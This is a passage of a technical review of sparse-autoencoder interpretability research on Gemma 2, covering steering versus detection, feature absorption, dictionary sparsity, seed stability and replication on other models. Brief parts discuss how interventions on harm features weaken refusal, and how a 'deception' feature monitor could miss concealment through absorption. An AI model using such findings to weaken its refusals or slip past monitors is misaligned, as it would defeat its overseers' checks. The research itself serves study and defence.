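| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Feature picked using the examples | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
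| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable | not applicable |

The ratings are whole numbers, so a reply scores either zero or at least 1. The labelled features' average of 0.165 therefore means that only 8% to 17% of the replies produced with them included the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent. With prompting, more than half of the 9B model's replies met all three criteria.

The detection test measures the label and the feature together. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts from the label, so a wrong label lowers the feature's score but not the scores of methods trained on those texts. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training examples to pick the best detector from the dictionary, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries often contain a good detector for the concept under a different label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which they say tend to describe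 individual tokens and miss broader ideas. But word counts did about as well as the features picked this way, so those features may detect little more than vocabulary.

Better detection did not improve steering. The picked features steered slightly worse than the labelled ones, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than either. The gap between detecting a concept and producing it is therefore not specific to dictionary features. A direction can separate two sets of texts by responding to something that accompanies the concept, in which case adding it may not produce the concept.

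Using dictionaries trained on the base model to study a chat model does not explain the poor results either. The labelled features detected concepts less well in the 9B model, where the dictionaries were trained on the chat model itself, than in the 2B model (average AUROC of 0.645 against 0.745).

### Features that detect and features that produce

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench steered with the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to a concept in the text, from output features, which make the model write about it. Both of their scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction favours most according to the logit lens. The input score is

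S_in = share of the feature's top activating tokens that are among those 20

The score is the fraction of sentences in which the most strongly activating token is on the list. Each score is based on 20 to 100 sentences. For example, if the token is on the list in 41 of 50 sentences, the score is 0.82.

For the output score, they run the model once on the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature there. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest:

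S_out = (1 − r/V) × p, minus the same quantity without steering

Here r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is almost 1 for any token near the top of the ranking. The output score is then roughly how much steering raises the probability of a token the feature promotes.

One feature at layer 8 responds to "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

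Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of the 2B and 9B models, using the 16k dictionaries. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly accompany their main word. For example, a feature for "contact" at layer 18 of the 2B model made the model write "lenses".

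They then repeated the AxBench steering test on the 9B chat model, keeping only features above a minimum output score:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report that their filtered features scored two to three times as high as AxBench's published results, but the gain over their own unfiltered run was smaller, at 86% for layer 20 and 21% for layer 31. Their unfiltered score at layer 31 was already nearly three times the published one, which they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Small differences between AxBench scores from different papers therefore mean little.

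The filter also removes the concepts whose features score low, while the published scores for other methods cover all the concepts. At layer 20, the filtered features reached 91% of LoRA's score, but LoRA might also have scored higher on the remaining concepts than on the full set. A fair comparison would score every method on the same reduced set.

In another test, filtering roughly doubled how often steered text contained a feature's listed tokens. This result is partly circular, because the output score measures whether steering promotes those tokens. The AxBench result is better evidence because its judge scores text for the concept in the label.

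Most searches on Gemma 2 select features by their activity, which gives little reason to expect those features to control the behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), whose experiments include Gemma 2 2B, found that adding more top-ranked features did not steadily improve steering with any selection method it tested.

A feature with a low output score may still have an effect. The score measures only whether the feature directly promotes certain words, and a middle-layer feature may work through later features instead. For example, the unknown-entity feature in the 2B model is supposed to make the model decline a question, and a list of 20 tokens may not capture that effect. Testing such a feature requires measuring the model's behaviour directly.

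### Better labels

A label can also describe the feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared two descriptions of 100 random features from 16k Gemma Scope dictionaries, one based on the texts that activate the feature and the other on the words its direction makes more likely. The two were similar for 41% of the features. Combining them gave a broader description for 23% and a more accurate one for another 23%.

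Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, still labeled features from the texts that activate them, but instead of labels written by a language model they used the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They matched features to tags by how often each feature fired in a post. For each of 11 sites, they kept the 50 best matches among features with an output score above 0.001. They then steered the 9B chat model at layers 17 and 32, which have only base-model dictionaries.

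On several sites, the features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, though prompting still did better. Dropping the output-score filter made only a modest difference. These results seem to conflict with AxBench's finding that better detectors do not steer better. The studies probably differ because AxBench had to find a feature for every concept, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the best matches. Their results show that some features produce what they detect, especially for topics such as baseball, but they don't show that a typical feature does.

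They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some replies that clearly included the concept. AxBench scores may therefore understate how well steering works, both with features and with other methods.

Even a successful steering test may reveal only part of a feature's effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered the 2B chat model with feature 3997 at layer 20, which fires on statements such as a model's disclaimer that it is an AI. They varied the strength from −400 to 400, compared with an average residual vector length of 772. At −200, the disclaimer disappeared and the model wrote coherent text as a collective "we". A test at a single strength could easily have missed this change. They conclude that the label describes when the feature is active, not its causal role. The result may still fit the label, since a model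 that stops presenting itself as an AI has to write in some other voice.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that steering with several features at once harmed unrelated tasks, such as writing recipes, more than steering with random directions that distorted the residual stream equally. A larger effect than random directions have is therefore weak evidence for a feature's label, because the model may be more sensitive to feature directions in general. Ferrando and colleagues used random features as their control, which is a stricter comparison.

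### Good label scores from untrained models

Most label scores test only whether a description predicts when the feature fires. This is true of the interpretability checks that Lieberum and colleagues summarise for the 9B model, in which human raters judged the features and a language model tried to predict their activations from written explanations.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether such scores depend on the model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained other SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge whether each feature fired on marked tokens in a text.

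In the 6.9B model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, and the scores fell close to chance.

One possible explanation is that a random network still processes the same word similarly each time, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word. A label such as "the word 'river'" is then accurate and scores well, even though the network has learned nothing about rivers.

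A different measure did distinguish the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens, which is low if the feature fires mostly on one token. In the trained models, entropy increased with depth, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random models, entropy was generally lower, and features did not become more complex in later layers.

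Korznikov and colleagues got a similar result by randomising part of the dictionary instead of the language model. Dictionaries with frozen random encoders or decoders scored comparably to fully trained ones on interpretability.

Heap and colleagues' result means that a Gemma Scope feature's high label score is not evidence that Gemma 2 learned to compute the concept. The label can still be right, and the problem is less of a concern for features that fire on many different words, as the unknown-entity feature does. Heap and colleagues did not test Gemma 2, and they do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing meaningful.

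### Which claims need an output-side test

To support a claim that a feature causes a behaviour, researchers need an output-side test, in which they change the feature and measure what the model does. If the claim is about the model's ordinary behaviour, the change has to stay within the feature's normal range. A claim that a feature predicts something, such as a text's language, does not need this test.

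Successful steering alone does not confirm a feature's label. For example, the jailbreak defence was built from Llama features with unrelated labels. A test of the label should measure something that the label predicts and a simpler explanation does not.

The main claims about Gemma 2 differ widely in how well they meet this standard:

| What the feature or group supposedly represents | Model | Output-side test | Result |
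|---|---|---|---|
| The language of a text | 9B base | Steering at about natural strength | Output switched language in 85% to 98% of cases |
| Confidence in an answer | 9B base | Removal, with random features as a control | Entropy fell by almost half, accuracy barely changed |
| Harmful content that leads to refusal | 2B chat | Rescaling, with a weak random control | Refusal features weakened by 48% |
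| An unknown entity | 2B chat | Steering, then tests at natural strength | Large effect far above the natural range, little within it |
| Texas as a step towards Austin | 2B base | Swap with California features, beyond natural strength | Top answer changed to Sacramento |
| Verbal reasoning in mathematics | 9B chat | Gentle steering, without a random control | Accuracy changed by −0.4 to +2.7 points |
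| An unanswerable question | 9B chat | None | No evidence of an effect |
| A need for unavailable information | 2B chat | None | No evidence of an effect |

Researchers could test the last two by swapping the feature's value between matched questions, as Che and Li did for entities.

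## Whether the same features appear in another dictionary

Each Gemma 2 feature comes from one dictionary, so a finding about it could depend on that dictionary's width, L0, layer or random starting point instead of on Gemma 2. Research on dictionaries suggests that broad concepts usually reappear in other dictionaries, but the exact cases on which a feature fires often change.

### A test with a known answer

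Nobody has a full list of the names Gemma 2 recognises, so it is hard to tell which cases an entity feature misses. The first letter of a word is much easier to check. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used first letters to test Gemma Scope's 16k and 65k residual-stream dictionaries at every layer of the 2B base model.

Their prompts gave a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, as in "dog has the first letter:". They recorded the activation at the new word and trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words. They used the probes' results on the other 20% as the standard, because these show how much information about spelling the activations contain. For each letter, they then took the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe. One or two features usually stood out, but no dictionary classified the words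 as well as the probes did.

In a 16k dictionary for layer 3 with an L0 of 59, feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the "starts with S" probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

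The model also uses this part of feature 1085. Ablating the feature reduced the correct letter's lead over the other letters far more than ablating any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating the rest of it had no significant effect. A label such as "the word 'short'" would leave out the fact that the feature also supplies the first letter.

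They call this failure feature absorption, and it follows from the penalty on active features. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Suppose the two are perpendicular and each has strength 1, so the activation is s + w. There are two ways to reconstruct it exactly:

separate features: 1 × s + 1 × w, with a penalty of 2λ

one combined feature: √2 × (s + w)/√2, with a penalty of λ

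Training favours a "short" feature that includes the first letter and a "starts with S" feature that does not activate on "short", because this option has the lower loss. Absorption can lower the loss in the same way whenever one concept occurs only together with a more general one. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations built from four known directions. The dictionary recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another.

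### How common absorption is

To measure absorption in Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main features for that letter stayed silent. They then ablated the other features to find which one mattered most for spelling the word. A word counted as absorbed if that feature had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's (measured in the model's output scores):

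absorption rate = absorbed words ÷ words the probe classifies correctly

The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, and it showed no obvious pattern across layers. It is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words whose first letter comes from several features together and words on which the main feature fires only weakly. The measure stops working after layer 17, because attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt by then, so ablating features at the word has little effect.

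Absorption mainly affects recall. Features in low-L0 dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in high-L0 dictionaries showed the reverse. A feature can therefore look reliable when researchers inspect the texts that activate it, yet fail to activate on many others where it should. This may help explain why Tian and colleagues found well-labelled features that did not activate on half or more of the new texts written to match them.

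### When a feature stays silent

A feature's failure to activate is weak evidence that the model is not representing the concept. For example, the unknown-entity feature failed to activate on nearly half of the newly released songs, but a more specific feature, such as one for unfamiliar foreign titles, could have activated on some of them instead.

Absorption might also help explain why the unknown feature accounted for less of the gap in refusals in Che and Li's swaps than the difference of averages did. An average includes whatever the more specific features contribute, which is missing from a single feature's value. However, nobody has looked for absorbing features among the entities.

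The activation's component along the feature's decoder direction, x·d, is more useful than the feature's value before the JumpReLU threshold, because the absorbing feature also adds to x·d. In the calculation above, the "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short", but the activation still has a component of 1 along s. Overlapping directions can also raise x·d, so researchers would need to compare it with a probe on the same cases. Checking the feature's value before the threshold would not solve the problem. In Chanin and colleagues' artificial example, the encoder had learned to make that value low when the specific feature was present.

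This matters most for safety. A "deception" feature might fail to activate when a model conceals something because a narrower feature for that kind of concealment activates instead. A monitor that relied on only the general feature would then miss the concealment.

### Wider dictionaries

A wider dictionary can also replace a general feature with several narrower ones, which is called splitting. Chanin and colleagues found two features for the letter L in a 16k dictionary for layer 0, one for lowercase (7112) and one for uppercase (7657). Splitting is easier to handle than absorption because the new features divide the cases in a recognisable way. A probe that uses both L features performs much better than one that uses either alone, so the researchers detected splits by adding features to a probe one at a time and looking for F1 jumps above 0.03.

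A wider dictionary could use its extra features only for such refinements, or it could also add concepts that the narrower one lacks. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by inserting features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the new feature supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. A rise in error means that the feature duplicates information already represented there, so it should replace its counterparts rather than be added alongside them.

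Leask and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-2, but they repeated this one with the 16k and 32k Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of the 2B model. Features in the 32k dictionary that had a cosine similarity below 0.4 with every feature in the 16k dictionary tended to reduce the error, while more similar ones tended to increase it. By adding the first group and swapping in the second, they could move gradually from the smaller dictionary to the larger one. The larger dictionary therefore contains both new features and reworked versions of features in the smaller one.

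Features count as "similar" here at a cosine similarity of 0.4, a looser cutoff than the 0.7 used for GPT-2. A similarity of 0.4 is far above chance in 2,304 dimensions, but two directions that similar share only 16% of their squared length (0.4² = 0.16). A feature in the 16k dictionary may therefore have a related feature in the 32k dictionary that behaves quite differently.

The features in a larger dictionary are not necessarily more basic. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. The larger dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty but has no feature for "blue". Leask and colleagues found signs of such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the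 decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second SAE split an "Einstein" feature into parts related to science, fame, Germany and words starting with E, among others. It explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, so the decomposition is far from complete.

Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of seven widths at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, more than at any other layer. The six widths from 16k to 524k used matching sparsity penalties, but the 1M dictionaries used different ones, so comparisons with them mix the effects of width and sparsity. The 16k dictionaries were also trained on only half as much text as the next five widths, which could account for some of the difference between them.

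Search methods can also be sensitive to dictionary width. Lieberum and colleagues found that features in wider dictionaries generally fire less often. Andrylie and colleagues require a language feature to fire on more than 10% of tokens, so their method would probably exclude more features in a wider dictionary, even if the model's representation of the language were unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues' worst-case ranking would miss a known-entity feature that split into one feature for each of the four entity types, because none of the four would rank highly. A fair comparison has to allow a group of features in one dictionary to match a single feature in another.

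### Dictionaries with a different L0

A low L0 can also distort features that do not belong to a hierarchy. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained dictionaries on artificial activations for which they knew the average number of active directions. When a dictionary's L0 was below this number, its features mixed in concepts that tended to occur with their own, and negative amounts of concepts that tended not to. For example, a feature for French poetry might include a small negative amount of the Harry Potter concept.

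A small calculation shows why training rewards this mixing. Suppose concept a has the direction (1, 0) and concept b has the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1. Half of the activations contain only a and half contain both, but the dictionary may use only one feature at a time:

| Direction of the feature | Squared error on (1, 0) | Squared error on (1, 1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), concept a alone | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
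| (0.8, 0.6), a mixture | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

The mixed feature reconstructs the activations better, although it represents neither concept properly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing in a larger example with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average. With an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary containing exactly the right directions had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0, a standard way to evaluate SAEs, would therefore favor the wrong dictionary. Too low an L0 affected every feature. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct.

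The right L0 for a real model is unknown, so they looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary itself. Features that contain parts of the same concepts should overlap more, which they measured as

overlap = average of |cosine similarity| over all pairs of decoder directions

In the artificial examples, the overlap was lowest at the correct L0. The researchers then trained their own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. At layer 5, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that read only a few features worked best around that value. At layer 12, the overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK dictionaries and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU ones.

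Many Gemma Scope dictionaries have a much lower L0, including the one in the public demo (71) and those Leask and colleagues compared (about 40). If the optimum carries over to them, their features probably mix related concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this contributes to the poor steering results in AxBench, since adding a mixed feature pushes the model towards several concepts at once. They did not test this, and they trained their JumpReLU dictionaries differently from Gemma Scope's. They also describe the overlap as better at ruling out bad L0 values than at finding an exact optimum, because at layer 5 it barely changed over a wide range of L0.

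The first-letter test seems to point to a lower optimum. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest single features at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12 and 50 to 100 in later layers. But the two tests measure different things. Spreading a concept over several features lowers scores on a test of single features, but not on a probe that can read 16 of them, as the probes at layer 12 did. The best L0 may also differ between features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this because they found signs that an L0 of 750 was too high for some features and too low for others. Gemma Scope has several L0 versions of each dictionary, so researchers can repeat a search at a higher and a lower value without new training.

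### Another random seed

Even two dictionaries with the same settings can differ, because training starts from random directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in the random seed. They matched features between the dictionaries to make the overall similarity as high as possible. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The dictionaries shared only 30% of features in a 131k dictionary for an MLP in Llama 3 8B and 42% in a 32k dictionary for Pythia 160M.

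A feature can have a good label and still not recur in another dictionary. One Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well (a score of 0.865). Its closest match in a dictionary trained with another seed had a similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. With nine seeds, about 35% of features still appeared in only one dictionary. Larger dictionaries shared fewer features, while longer training increased the overlap.

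In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 to see which features recur. They called a feature stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it had one in at most 5%. With TopK dictionaries, which keep a fixed number of features per token (64 here), 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. With JumpReLU dictionaries, the type used in Gemma Scope, 62% were stable and 3% unstable when the dictionaries averaged a similar number of active features per token. Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries and also required the encoders to match, so their shares are not directly comparable with these.

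The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency.

Individual unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space. For example, in a two-dimensional region, one run might produce features pointing north and east, and another might produce features pointing north-east and south-east. Both pairs can represent everything in the region, but no feature in one closely matches a feature in the other. When a Gemma 2 feature doesn't recur in a second dictionary, it may therefore be worth checking whether a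 few features there can together reproduce its direction.

The share of features that recur across seeds also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which label scores often failed to do in Heap and colleagues' experiment. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, a much smaller share of features was stable. Recurring when a dictionary is retrained with a new seed is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than having an accurate label.

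There is little evidence on whether Gemma 2 dictionaries trained from different seeds learn the same features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on several models, including Gemma 2, and found both stable and unstable features in all of them. In Gemma 2, instability generally decreased with depth. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that the field should prioritise consistent features, compared two seeds of several dictionary types at layer 12 of the 2B model. Features matched most closely between seeds for TopK dictionaries. JumpReLU dictionaries were much more consistent than they had been on Pythia 160M but less consistent than TopK, whereas in GPT-2 JumpReLU was more consistent than TopK. Different measures or training methods could explain the conflict, so neither result gives a reliable estimate of how consistent Gemma Scope's features would be across seeds.

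Gemma Scope alone can't be used to estimate how often features would reappear with a different random seed, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team used the same seed for every dictionary, as it told Paulo and Belrose. Versions of one dictionary with different sparsity (L0) therefore probably started from the same directions. Finding a feature in two of them shows that it persists when sparsity changes, but it might not appear if training started from different directions.

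### From one layer to the next

The shared seed also complicates comparisons between layers. A feature should often have a counterpart in the next layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what is there. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) tested this in Gemma 2 by correcting for differences in scale and threshold, then pairing features in neighbouring layers by their weights. It found that some features persist over several layers.

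The paper also used the pairs to skip a layer, estimating the activation after it from the features before it and their partners' directions. From the tenth layer onwards, this barely harmed the model's performance. But if a layer changes the residual stream only slightly, even a crude estimate of its output will work well. The similarity between paired weights is harder to interpret because it probably depends on the shared seed, as Paulo and Belrose point out. Two features may end up close together partly because they started from the same direction. Repeating the comparison with a new seed for each layer would show how much of the match comes from the model.

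The apparent persistence also depends on how strictly researchers define a match. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites the pairing work for the view that most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted two features as a match only if their activations had a correlation of at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% in later layers. These figures should not be assumed to hold for Gemma 2.

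Simple features may be the most likely to persist from one layer to the next. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), which studies GPT-2 and Gemma features, compared the labels of features paired between layers 5 and 6. The average label similarity was 0.682 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 0.157 for the pairs with the least similar. The first group consisted overwhelmingly of features for single names, such as "Cruz" and "Scott", so the result is little evidence about whether a feature for uncertainty or refusal keeps its meaning from layer to layer.

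Arad and colleagues found a shift from input features to output features across layers, so a direction that persists can also change its role. Steering results from one layer need rechecking at another, even if the feature's direction is almost the same.

### Which findings have been rechecked

Some of the main findings about Gemma 2 have support from a second dictionary. In most of these cases, another group looked for the same concept, but nobody compared the two features. The table separates these cases from those in which someone did compare them.

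| Finding | Found again in another dictionary | Same feature matched across dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| Known and unknown entities | Yes, at other layers of the 2B model and in the 9B | No test reported for width, L0 or seed |
| Harm and refusal | Yes, in a crosscoder and in separately trained dictionaries for the 2B model | No test reported |
| Text in a particular language | Yes, in residual-stream and MLP dictionaries for both sizes | Only for the shared French and Spanish feature, within single dictionaries |
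| Reasoning | Candidates at several layers, but none passed the stricter tests | No test reported |
| Need for unavailable information | Yes, in two crosscoders for the 2B model | Similar description, but no comparison of directions reported |

Language features have the broadest support. Different research groups found features for the same languages in dictionaries trained on different parts of the model, and separately trained dictionaries for the 9B model could also be used to control its output language. The shortage of features specific to English is less certain. Andrylie and colleagues suggest that it arises because dictionaries split English into many rare features. If so, even fewer English features should pass their filter as dictionaries get wider. This could be tested on the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model without training new dictionaries.

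Minder and colleagues' crosscoder and Galichin and colleagues' own dictionaries both contain features related to refusal, but neither result confirms the seven refusal features that Yeo and colleagues identified. Yeo and colleagues repeated their search with different harmful requests but the same dictionaries, so they tested only whether the features depend on the prompts.

The entity features would be the easiest to recheck. In Gemma Scope's numbering, the known feature is at layer 12, which has dictionaries of all seven widths, and the unknown feature is at layer 14, which has only two. Researchers could find the known feature's closest match in each wider dictionary, then test both that match and a small group of related features on the same held-out entities. If the single match got worse while the group stayed accurate, the feature would have split. If both got worse, the original result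 would look more like an accident of the 16k dictionary. Galeone and colleagues' layer 22 feature for invented names cannot replace this test, because it came from different entities and had no effect on refusals.

A second dictionary could change a negative result about reasoning features. Ma and colleagues rejected candidate features partly because they did not activate on some paraphrased reasoning, but absorption can cause this even in a feature for a real concept. For example, feature 6510 tracks words starting with S fairly well but does not activate on "short". All the Gemma 2 candidates came from dictionaries of 16,384 features, so testing other widths and L0 values would show whether the failures are specific to those dictionaries. Candidates that activated on text without any reasoning would still be rejected, because absorption explains only missing activations.

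## How far findings about Gemma 2 hold for other models

A feature found in every Gemma 2 dictionary could still be specific to Gemma 2. Researchers have repeated a few of the main experiments on other models, mostly Llama 3.1 8B. The effects are usually in the same direction as in Gemma 2, but some are smaller and one disappears.

### Why so much work uses Gemma 2

Gemma 2 was the easiest model to study. Its weights are open, Google DeepMind had already trained dictionaries for every layer of the 2B and 9B models, and anyone can look up a feature on Neuronpedia without running the model. Using a trained dictionary also takes little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that a single 48 GB graphics card can run the 9B model together with the encoder of a 131k dictionary. The paper's main results use the layer 20 dictionary that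 has explanations on Neuronpedia. Researchers also had reason to stay with the 2B and 9B models because they could compare new steering methods with AxBench's published scores.

Researchers continued to use Gemma 2 after Google released Gemma 3. Chen and colleagues, for example, built HalluSAE on Gemma 2 9B in 2026. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on biosecurity questions, compared the behaviour of five model architectures but examined features only in Gemma 2 2B and the small Gemma 4 E2B. It warns that its claims about features are not yet as broadly supported as its behavioural findings.

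Researchers can now repeat many Gemma 2 experiments on other model families without training new dictionaries, by using Llama Scope, a suite of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, or *Qwen-Scope*.

### What is particular to Gemma 2

The technical report, *Gemma 2*, describes several choices that could affect the findings:

| Property of Gemma 2 | What it could affect |
|---|---|
| Small size (most studies use the 2B or 9B) | Planning, two-step recall |
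| The 2B and 9B learned from a larger model's probabilities | Entity recognition, confidence |
| A larger model wrote most of the sample answers for chat training, all in English | Knowledge refusal, refusal in other languages |
| Normalisation before and after every attention and MLP block | Steering strengths |
| Caps on attention scores and output scores | The size of steering and attribution effects |
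| Every second attention layer covers only 4,096 tokens | Little, since most prompts are far shorter |
| No reported training on long reasoning | Reasoning features |

The training from a larger model's probabilities, called distillation, may matter most for the entity features. The loss compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next word w:

loss = −Σ P_larger(w) log P_smaller(w)

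If the larger model can't recall where a player was born, it may spread its probability over many cities, and the smaller models learn to do the same. This could give them an unusually clear signal about which names are obscure.

Chat training could have the opposite effect. When the larger model correctly gave an obscure player's birthplace, the 2B model was trained to state a birthplace it could not recall. This may have taught it to guess, and might help explain why it answers most questions about unfamiliar entities even though its training included examples of hedging and refusal. Both effects are speculative. The 27B model could serve as a partial control for the first effect, because Google pre-trained it without distillation, but Gemma Scope has dictionaries for only three of its layers.

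The cap on output scores makes large effects look smaller:

capped score = 30 × tanh(raw score ÷ 30)

Gemma 2's cap turns a raw score of 30 into 22.8 and a raw score of 60 into 28.9, so an edit that doubles the raw score from 30 to 60 adds only about 6 to the final score. The cap never changes the order of the words, so it doesn't affect logit lens rankings. But a formula such as HalluSAE's, which multiplies a feature's strength by its direct effect on a word, can overstate the change in the final score.

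Steering strengths do not carry over between models, because their residual stream vectors differ in length. In their attention tests, Ferrando and colleagues used α = 100 for Gemma 2 but α = 20 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### The same experiments on other models

The table sets the main Gemma 2 results beside the closest result from another model. All the Llama results are for Llama 3.1 8B except the one on language features.

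| Finding | Gemma 2 | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown feature fires on newly released songs | 53% (2B), 55% (9B) | 76% (Llama) |
| Known feature fires on the same songs | 6% (2B), 22% (9B) | 13.4% (Llama) |
| Steering with the unknown feature raises refusals | Yes, to nearly 100% in the 2B | Yes, with a weaker effect (Llama) |
| Steering with the known feature lowers refusals | Slightly (2B) | No (Llama) |
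| Changing harm features weakens refusal features | By 0.48, against 0.05 for random features (2B) | By 0.51, against 0.19 (Llama) |
| The same change lowers the probability of a refusal's usual first word | By 0.71, against 0.06 (2B) | By 0.37, against 0.04 (Llama) |
| Refusal features predict the response to disguised requests | Accuracy 0.86, probe 0.68 (2B) | Accuracy 0.75, probe 0.51 (Llama) |
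| Removing mixed confidence features lowers entropy | By 47% (9B) | By 75% (Llama) |
| Some features respond mainly to one language | Yes (2B and 9B) | Yes (Llama 3.2 1B) |
| "Texas" is a step between Dallas and Austin | Yes, on one prompt (2B) | Yes (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |
| The model plans a particular rhyming word | Not in the couplet tested (2B) | Yes (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Judging by the new songs, the entity features separate the two groups at least as well in Llama as in Gemma 2. There is also good evidence that they affect attention in Llama. Steering with the unknown feature reduced attention to the name significantly more than each of the ten random features did, and steering with the known feature raised it more than seven of the ten did.

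The effects on refusal are harder to compare. The unsteered Llama model already declined many of the questions about unknown entities, so steering had less room to raise the rate. Ferrando and colleagues therefore tested questions about known entities too. Steering with the known feature did not reduce refusals, even though there were many to reduce. Its effect in Gemma 2 was also slight, so there is little evidence from either family that this feature makes a chat model more willing to answer. The Llama experiment also used steering and weight edits, so it does not show whether the features matter at their normal strength.

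Even unedited models differ greatly in how often they refuse questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a Llama model refused 62.9% of questions in the trivia dataset PopQA, while a Qwen model refused 1.7%. It also trained probes to predict which replies would be wrong or refusals. Llama's probe beat the best predictor based on the prompt text by 24.9 percentage points, and by 20.8 when all refusals were excluded, so most of the signal in Llama concerned whether an attempted answer was right. The probe's advantage was much smaller in Qwen, so a finding about uncertainty in one model family may not hold in another.

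For harm and refusal, the margin over random features is smaller in Llama (0.32) than in Gemma 2 (0.43). This may be partly because Yeo and colleagues multiplied the harm features by −3 in both models, although their tuning had selected −3 for Gemma 2 and only −1 for Llama. They also found Llama more sensitive to interventions in general. The random edits weakened Llama's refusal features by 19% but barely changed the probability of refusing, which suggests that the strength of those features is a noisier measure in Llama.

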